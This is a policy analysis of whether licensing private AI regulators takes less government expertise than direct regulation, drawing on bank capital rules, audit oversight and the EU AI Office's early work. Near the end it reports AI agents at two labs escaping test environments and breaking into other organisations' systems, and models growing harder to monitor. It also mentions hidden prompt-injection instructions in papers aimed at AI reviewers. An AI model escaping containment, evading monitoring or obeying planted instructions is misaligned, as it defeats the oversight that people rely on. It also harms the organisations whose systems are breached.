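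An agency could test its experts' judgement by asking each of them, before a model's release, how likely outsiders are to break a particular safeguard within six months, and then comparing the answers with what happened. The agency would need little expertise beyond the ability to check the results, and over several years it should be able to identify experts who consistently underestimate the risk. It would learn much less about how well they judge the risk of catastrophes, because it would have no results to compare.

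### Rivals as informants

Hadfield and Clark suggest that private regulators will monitor one another, since a firm that exposes a competitor's cheating may win that competitor's clients. A rival knows where to look, and can sometimes prove its case in a way that officials can follow. For example, a rival that accuses a competitor of approving a model with weak safeguards can show officials the wording that gets past those safeguards. The officials may need a biologist to judge whether the model's answer is dangerous, but they don't need to know how to attack a model.

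Other accusations are harder to prove, because a rival regulator can test the public version of a model but cannot see its competitor's files or the models a developer uses internally. A rival can see more when it takes over a developer from another regulator. The agency could require the old regulator to hand over its files and the new one to report any serious discrepancy. The new regulator would have a reason to expose its predecessor's mistakes, but it would be less willing to do so if that embarrassed its new client.

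Private regulators may also make more money by not reporting each other's failures. Suppose two of them each save $1 million a year by skimping, and each knows about the other. If one reports the other, it wins business worth $3 million, but the other retaliates and both have to do thorough work from then on. Reporting is worthwhile only if the firm expects that both would otherwise have kept skimping for less than three years. The firms don't need an explicit agreement to stay silent, and in a market with three or four firms whose staff used to work together, each could easily guess what the others would do.

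In 2021, the European Commission found that the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had colluded for more than five years not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of about €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

A licensing agency could offer the same bargain, letting the first private regulator to confess keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark recognise the risk of collusion and suggest addressing it through competition law and perhaps limits on market share. Governments already employ lawyers and economists who can handle these matters. But officials would still have to work out whom to believe when an accuser had no simple way to demonstrate the claim.

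### A floor under the banks' own models

Bank supervisors have long relied on the calculations of firms that know more than they do. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. The Basel Committee, in which the world's main bank supervisors agree common standards, set the first international capital rules in 1988. A bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and had to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of the total. Ordinary company loans all had a weight of 100 per cent, so a loan of €100 million needed €8 million of capital regardless of how likely the borrower was to repay.

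That was simple but crude, and it gave banks a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who paid more interest. Under rules agreed in 2004, a bank could use its own model to estimate each borrower's chance of default, if its supervisor approved the model. A formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. With a weight of 40 per cent, the same loan needed only €3.2 million. Supervisors accepted this partly because banks knew their borrowers best, and the argument for regulatory markets is similar.

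*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, studies German banks, which moved to the new system one portfolio at a time from 2007. This allowed a comparison of loans under the old and new rules within the same bank. The banks' default estimates for loans under the new rules were about 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Those loans defaulted more often than loans under the old rules, yet needed less capital. The understatement was greater at banks that stood to gain more from it.

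The banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safe, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated. Skilled German supervisors had approved the models. This is evidence that expertise alone may not catch a firm that understates risk by small amounts across thousands of estimates that each look reasonable.

Results also varied from one bank's model to another. In 2013, the Basel Committee reported on an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their assessments differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10 per cent.

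In 2017, the Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard weights. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and its minimum capital rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. Lowering its own estimate further, to €40 billion, would not reduce that minimum. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025.

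The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a wrong model, though it doesn't identify which models are wrong. Experts had to set the standard weights, but they could do it once for all banks, and checking a bank against the floor is mostly arithmetic. Simple measures can also be informative. In 2012, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England found that, among about 100 large banks, the ratio of capital to total assets before the financial crisis predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio.

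The capital floor makes a bank whose loans really are safe hold more capital than it needs. Once the floor binds, the bank also has less reason to choose the safer of two borrowers with the same standard risk weight.

A comparable floor for AI could start from facts that an official can verify, such as how much computation a developer used to train a model, how many people use it and whether anyone can download it. A public schedule would use these facts to set a standard amount of independent red-teaming. A private regulator could require less if its own methods showed that a model was low-risk, but never less than 72.5 per cent of the standard. If the standard were 2,000 hours and the regulator thought 500 were enough, the developer would still have to accept 1,450. This would prevent private regulators from winning clients by offering almost no testing, while still letting them compete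 on skill.

Government could add a short test that every model must pass regardless of its private regulator's judgment, similar to China's refusal thresholds. It could also require a minimum number of days between the end of testing and release, or a minimum amount of insurance that rises with computation.

None of these would protect the public as broadly as capital protects depositors. A bank's capital absorbs a loss whether the cause is fraud, recession or a bad model, but 1,450 hours of red-teaming achieve little if the team tries the wrong attacks. An AI floor would therefore be useful against a lazy private regulator, but much less useful if the regulator is incompetent. The schedule would also go out of date as developers learned to get more capable models from the same amount of computation. Trout's fee on training runs uses "effective compute" to allow for such gains, but someone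 has to estimate them.

### Publishing the reports

Publishing private regulators' reports would let academics, journalists, insurers and rivals check them for mistakes at almost no cost to the agency. They could spot a trial with too few participants, for example, or a claim that the published results don't support.

But outsiders can only criticise what they can see. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency cannot be enough on its own, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. METR's review of the section on models automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report supports their argument. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An equally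 able reader with only the public report would have had to guess at some of this.

An assessor can partly make up for redactions by saying whether the missing material matters. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having redactions with no explanation.

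Some details should stay secret for a while, or permanently. Publishing successful attacks helps attackers, and publishing test questions lets developers train their models on the answers. American law on audit inspections offers a compromise. The inspecting board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. A licensing agency could treat flaws in a private regulator's methods the same way, though someone at the agency would have to judge whether the flaws had been fixed well enough.

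Reports of accidents and near misses may be more valuable than test reports. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer California's 2025 law, which requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards, to a law that relies on liability. They argue that cyber insurers struggled partly because, for two decades, most companies had to disclose attacks only when personal data was breached. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents would give insurers claims to study and help officials find more of the violations that private regulators miss. A reporting system first needs clerks and a clear definition of an incident, and needs people who can work out what the incidents have in common only later.

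### AI tools for the supervisor

In 2014 Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, said he dreamed of regulators tracking the global flow of money on a bank of monitors in close to real time. Hadfield and Clark report that some financial supervisors were experimenting with such technology by 2021. An AI licensing agency could go further, with a tool that reads every transcript from a red-teaming exercise, redoes the private regulator's statistics and compares its methods with the latest published attacks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise material too sensitive for an auditor to see. Such tools might be the most useful help available to an office with a few dozen staff.

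Officials can measure how well such a tool works without understanding how it works, by giving it both sound test results and results in which experts have planted flaws, and counting its mistakes. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of flawed results and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If 20 results out of 1,000 are flawed, it will flag 18 of them along with 49 sound ones. Officials then have 67 results to examine instead of 1,000, but nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, and separating them from the real flaws takes expertise in judging test results.

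AI may help with that judgement too. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. This is encouraging for officials who have to decide between a private regulator and its critics. But those officials may lack technical training, whereas the judges in the study lacked access to a text, which the debaters could quote to prove a point. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks that year. It helped where the judge could not see the source material, but gave mixed results elsewhere.

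Independence is a problem for AI tools as well as for people, because the strongest models come from the developers under supervision. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own writing above other models' writing of similar quality. An agency could use models from several companies and look closely at cases where they disagree, although models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

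Private regulators could also write their reports to fool the tool. In 2025, *Nikkei Asia* found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, some asking for a positive review. Software can easily find hidden text, such as white text on a white page, but it is harder to detect a report that presents weak evidence in the way most likely to get a particular model's approval. The agency would have to keep testing its tools against new tricks of this kind, and it would need people who can recognise a flawed assessment to write the test cases.

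## Whether overseeing the overseers takes less expertise than regulating developers directly

Every shortcut for supervising private regulators still requires a few officials who can recognise a flawed assessment. A government that regulated AI developers directly would need such officials too, along with people to test the developers' models. A regulatory market therefore reduces the expertise a government needs only if the testing it moves out of government takes more expert work than the supervision it creates.

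### The case that supervision takes less

Hadfield and Clark argue partly that licensing leaves a government with fewer organizations to oversee. If 1,000 companies build AI systems for some field, a government that regulates them directly has to deal with all of them. If it licenses private regulators instead, it deals with perhaps five or ten, and its officials can spend far longer on each.

The officials would also have easier work if judging a test is easier than inventing one. This is clearly true when an attack on a chatbot's safeguards works, because almost anyone can see that the chatbot has answered the forbidden question. It is much harder to judge a report that every attack failed, because the model may be safe or the attacks may have been poor. To find out which, an official has to think of attacks that the private regulator didn't try, which is close to inventing the test. Most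 final reports will list only failed attacks, because developers will usually fix a known problem before release.

Hadfield and Clark add that several private regulators would give government several sources of data and industry expertise. The agency overseeing them could compare their results, whereas a single public regulator would have only its own. But the comparison works only if the private regulators have tested similar models, so the agency might have to pay two of them to assess the same one.

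Developers would pay for most of the testing, which would take part of the cost off the public budget. Hadfield and Clark write that the model "might reduce" the funding government needs, but that it cannot end disputes over budgets. A levy on AI developers could also shift costs to industry while keeping the regulator public. The FDA already gets nearly half its budget from fees, mostly paid by the companies it regulates. But a levy would not free a public regulator from government pay scales and hiring rules, so private firms would still have an advantage in recruitment.

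Governments could also share the work. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that a country unable to regulate AI itself could admit any model verified by an IVO licensed by a trusted government. Only a few governments would then need much expertise. But countries can share direct regulation too, and many smaller drug agencies already rely on reviews by the FDA or its European counterpart.

### The case that it does not

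A regulatory market puts another layer between government and industry, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, and the firms in that layer have interests of their own. Suppose a developer tells its private regulator about 80 per cent of the serious problems it knows of, and the regulator passes on 80 per cent of what it hears. The government then hears of about 64 per cent of them. A good private regulator will also find problems the developer missed, which could leave the government better informed overall. But officials cannot tell whether they are learning more or less than before unless they do some testing themselves. They also get less practice, and may lose touch with developers' work as FAA engineers did with Boeing's.

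Competition between methods also adds work for the licensing agency. A direct regulator can choose one way of testing for bioweapons risk and learn it thoroughly, while a licensing agency has to judge whatever methods applicants propose, decide whether very different methods meet the same outcome target, and explain to rejected applicants what was wrong with their approach.

The political scientist Donald Kettl argued in *Sharing Power* (1993), a book about American government contracting, that a government that buys from private suppliers has to be a "smart buyer", which means knowing what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. A licensing agency faces much the same three problems when it sets an outcome target, chooses licensees and checks their work.

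Kettl found that government buys most successfully when it can describe what it wants and many firms sell it, because officials can then learn about price and quality from competition. When there are few suppliers and the product is hard to specify, officials need more expertise of their own. In one of his cases, the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, the Environmental Protection Agency depended so heavily on contractors that it struggled to judge their work. Frontier AI testing is more like Superfund than like routine purchases, because it has few suppliers and no agreed specification.

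In one respect, a licensing agency is worse placed than Kettl's buyer, because it neither pays the private regulator nor receives the service. An office manager soon notices if the cleaners skip a floor. In a regulatory market, the customer is the developer, which may be happy for its regulator to skip some of its work.

Licensed nuclear operators in Britain face a similar problem when they hire contractors for safety work. The regulator requires them to keep enough knowledgeable staff to specify the work, oversee it and judge the result, which it calls being an "intelligent customer". Operators don't have to be able to do everything their contractors do, which supports Hadfield's claim that supervisors need less capacity. But they can't contract out the expertise they need to supervise the work.

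In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors had increasingly turned to examining organisations' own systems of control, and so looked less directly at the work those systems were supposed to control. Someone who audits an auditor is a further step away from that work. Such audits can be cheap because they check something easier, such as whether the auditor has a procedure and followed it. If so, an agency whose tiny staff supervises eight private regulators may have stopped checking whether the models are safe.

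Supervisors can check auditors' work by repeating some of their tests. In Gujarat, back-checkers returned to the factories and measured the pollution again. Estimates of what it costs to supervise private AI regulators should therefore include some repeat testing of the AI models.

### A worked comparison

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the number of companies. The figures are illustrative and are given in expert-years, where one expert-year is one specialist working for one year.

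Direct regulation costs the government

F + N × h

and supervision of private regulators costs it

F + R × L + s × N × h

F is the size of the smallest team that can judge current methods, however many companies there are. N is the number of companies and h is the work of assessing each one. R is the number of private regulators, L is the work of supervising each licence, and s is the share of the private regulators' assessments that government repeats.

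| | Many companies | Few companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies (N) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Work per company (h) | 1 | 10 |
| Private regulators (R) | 8 | 4 |
| Work per licence (L) | 5 | 5 |
| Share rechecked (s) | 5% | 50% |
| Direct regulation, beyond F | 1,000 | 50 |
| Supervision, beyond F | 90 | 45 |

The first column might describe companies that sell AI tools for screening job applicants. Supervising eight licences takes 40 expert-years and rechecking takes 50, so government needs 91 per cent less expertise beyond F than it would for direct regulation. The second column is closer to frontier AI. Supervising the licences takes 20 expert-years and rechecking takes 25, and government needs only 10 per cent less expertise beyond F.

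F does not shrink in either case. If F is 30, the total falls from 1,030 to 120 in the large market but only from 80 to 75 in the small one.

If government rechecked only 5 per cent of the work in the small market too, supervision there would fall to 22.5 expert-years beyond F, but with five companies, officials would repeat only one assessment every four years. A lax private regulator would have little to fear, and the officials would get almost no practice at running tests. In the large market, the same percentage means 50 repeat assessments a year, which is enough to keep a team in practice.

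Supervision takes less public expertise than direct regulation only if

R × L < (1 − s) × N × h

In the small market, the left side is 20 and the right side is 25, so a small change can remove the saving. The saving disappears if government rechecks 60 per cent of the work or licenses a fifth private regulator to increase competition.

Hadfield and Freedman's version could need many more licences, because they want several IVOs to compete to verify each kind of claim, such as claims about bioweapons risk, child safety or self-harm. Five kinds of claim with three licensees each would mean 15 licences. Even if supervising each of these narrow licences took only two expert-years, the small market would need 55 expert-years beyond F, more than the 50 for direct regulation.

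The formulas may understate the expertise either approach needs. A direct regulator might also have to invent its tests. If that took another 20 expert-years, direct regulation of the small market would take 70 expert-years beyond F, and supervision would save more than a third of that. But a team that judges four competing methods may need to be larger than one that judges only its own. If this raised the supervisor's F by just five expert-years, the original saving in the small market would disappear. The game-theory model by Bova et al. cannot settle which approach needs less expertise, because it assumes that government and thorough private regulators are equally likely to catch an unsafe developer.

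The formulas also count only the government's experts. Private regulators still have to assess every company, and each needs its own core team. If each core team in the small market had 30 experts, like the government's, the four private regulators would employ 170 experts and the government 75, for a total of 245, compared with 80 under direct regulation.

If the underlying problem is that very few people anywhere can test a frontier model, a regulatory market makes the shortage worse at first. Hadfield and Clark would answer that private regulators can attract people from AI companies who would never take a government job. That is plausible, and probably the best argument for a regulatory market in a field with few developers. But the private regulators would also compete with the licensing agency for the people it needs for its own core team.

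### How much expertise others expect government to keep

Even people working out how to put regulatory markets into practice expect governments to need more capacity of their own. In April 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, which Hadfield used to direct, brought together 33 experts to work on this, and it published their findings in 2025. *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the institute's summary of the report, lists government capacity as one of three areas that needed more work. Governments would need clear goals for safe AI, stronger technical expertise and more responsive procedures for overseeing private regulators. The other areas were market infrastructure, such as licensing and insurance, and pilot projects.

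The institute also points to Canada, where the telecommunications company Telus worked with a private firm, Armilla AI, on an outside evaluation of its customer-service chatbot in two languages. The evaluation covered performance, robustness, bias and fairness. This example shows that private firms can assess an ordinary business system, but it doesn't show what an official would need to know to judge Armilla's work. The pilot projects could provide evidence on that question if the agencies running them recorded how much time they spent supervising each licence and how often a repeat assessment changed the result.

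Hadfield and Freedman, writing for Fathom, propose a sharper division of work, in which the private sector supplies the technical expertise and the state supplies legitimacy, minimum requirements, liability rules and licences. Yet they also want government to revoke an IVO's licence if technological change has made its methods obsolete, and they do not explain how a state without technical expertise would know. They are right about who should have authority over AI, but a licensing agency also needs technical knowledge.

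Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, were more sceptical. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, four common proposals for the United States. They concluded that no American agency was well placed or well funded enough to audit AI. If outside firms did the audits instead, government would have to trust that the auditors were independent and their audits accurate, which Guha and colleagues called "notoriously difficult".

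Guha and colleagues criticise the licensing of AI models or of the people who build and use them, so not all of their criticisms apply to licences for private regulators. One that does apply is that technical experts have not agreed on standards and metrics for qualities such as fairness. Public inspectors, private regulators and the officials supervising those regulators would all lack an agreed standard.

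Their analysis does not favour direct regulation either. They advise against creating a new super-agency for AI and want policymakers to explore ways of overseeing outside audits. They wrote soon after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, when it could reasonably be said that no agency was ready to regulate AI directly. Europe has since tried regulating AI through an agency.

### Europe's direct regulator

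The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that on 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks. The Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

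At the end of July, the office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Most of the AI safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

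Judging by these numbers, F might be a few dozen people, although the office has not yet shown that this is enough. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract jobs during 2027, some of them for lawyers and administrators. The technical specialists might know about red-teaming, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), biological weapons or AI chips. They would develop benchmarks, run evaluations and investigate possible violations. A regulatory market would move much of the benchmark and evaluation work to private firms, so direct regulation calls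 for a wider range of expertise inside government.

The terms will not make hiring easy. Contracts last one year at first and six at most, and applicants must be EU citizens who know two EU languages. Public bodies also compete for the same people. At least two AI Office staff moved to Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

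### Buying expertise without a regulatory market

The AI Office relies partly on outside help. It has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also offered contractors €9.08 million for technical help in six lots. Five of these cover particular risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader effects on society.

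FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads the consortium that won the contract on weapons. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), over three years the consortium will work with the office on risk scenarios and thresholds, red-team models and develop evaluation tools. Its members include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. This expertise is useful because the office's technical staff are strongest in cybersecurity.

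A government can therefore get private experts to invent tests without creating a regulatory market. The incentives are also better in one respect, because FAR.AI's client is the regulator, whereas a private regulator's clients are the developers it assesses. But this arrangement offers much less money. If all six lots last three years, the office is spending about €3 million a year on them, which will not attract the venture capital that Hadfield and Clark hope for.

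The office also has to be what Kettl calls a smart buyer. Its contractors help set the thresholds for dangerous models and brief it on new developments that could make those thresholds out of date. Officials need to know enough themselves to notice if a contractor is slow to mention that its earlier work is out of date.

The pool of outside experts is small here too. SaferAI, another member of the weapons consortium, was one of the organisations behind a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers firmly. SaferAI may well be right about enforcement, but officials who get its advice on risk have to separate that advice from its campaigning.

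### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, received additional questions.

The EU AI Office's first cases about particular incidents concern OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that story, says the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough.

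The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. As of 6 December, it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

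Resolving one dispute in these cases takes more legal expertise than AI expertise. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some legal experts doubt the law applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

The rest of the work so far has mostly required the expertise to judge what companies report. An official can count the incidents a company admits to without that expertise, but has to understand how companies contain and monitor AI agents to tell whether the list is likely to be complete and whether the new precautions would have stopped the attacks.

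This is direct regulation, yet much of it consists of reading what developers write about themselves. In November, several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in an open letter that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

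The worked comparison assumes that a direct regulator assesses every developer itself. A regulator that mainly reads developers' own reports spends much less on each developer, so a regulatory market would save it less. With private regulators, the AI Office would get more independent reports, because they would come from separate firms with access to the developers' systems. One of those firms might already have counted the summer's incidents, but officials would still have to decide whether to believe the count and whether the developers' new precautions were good enough.
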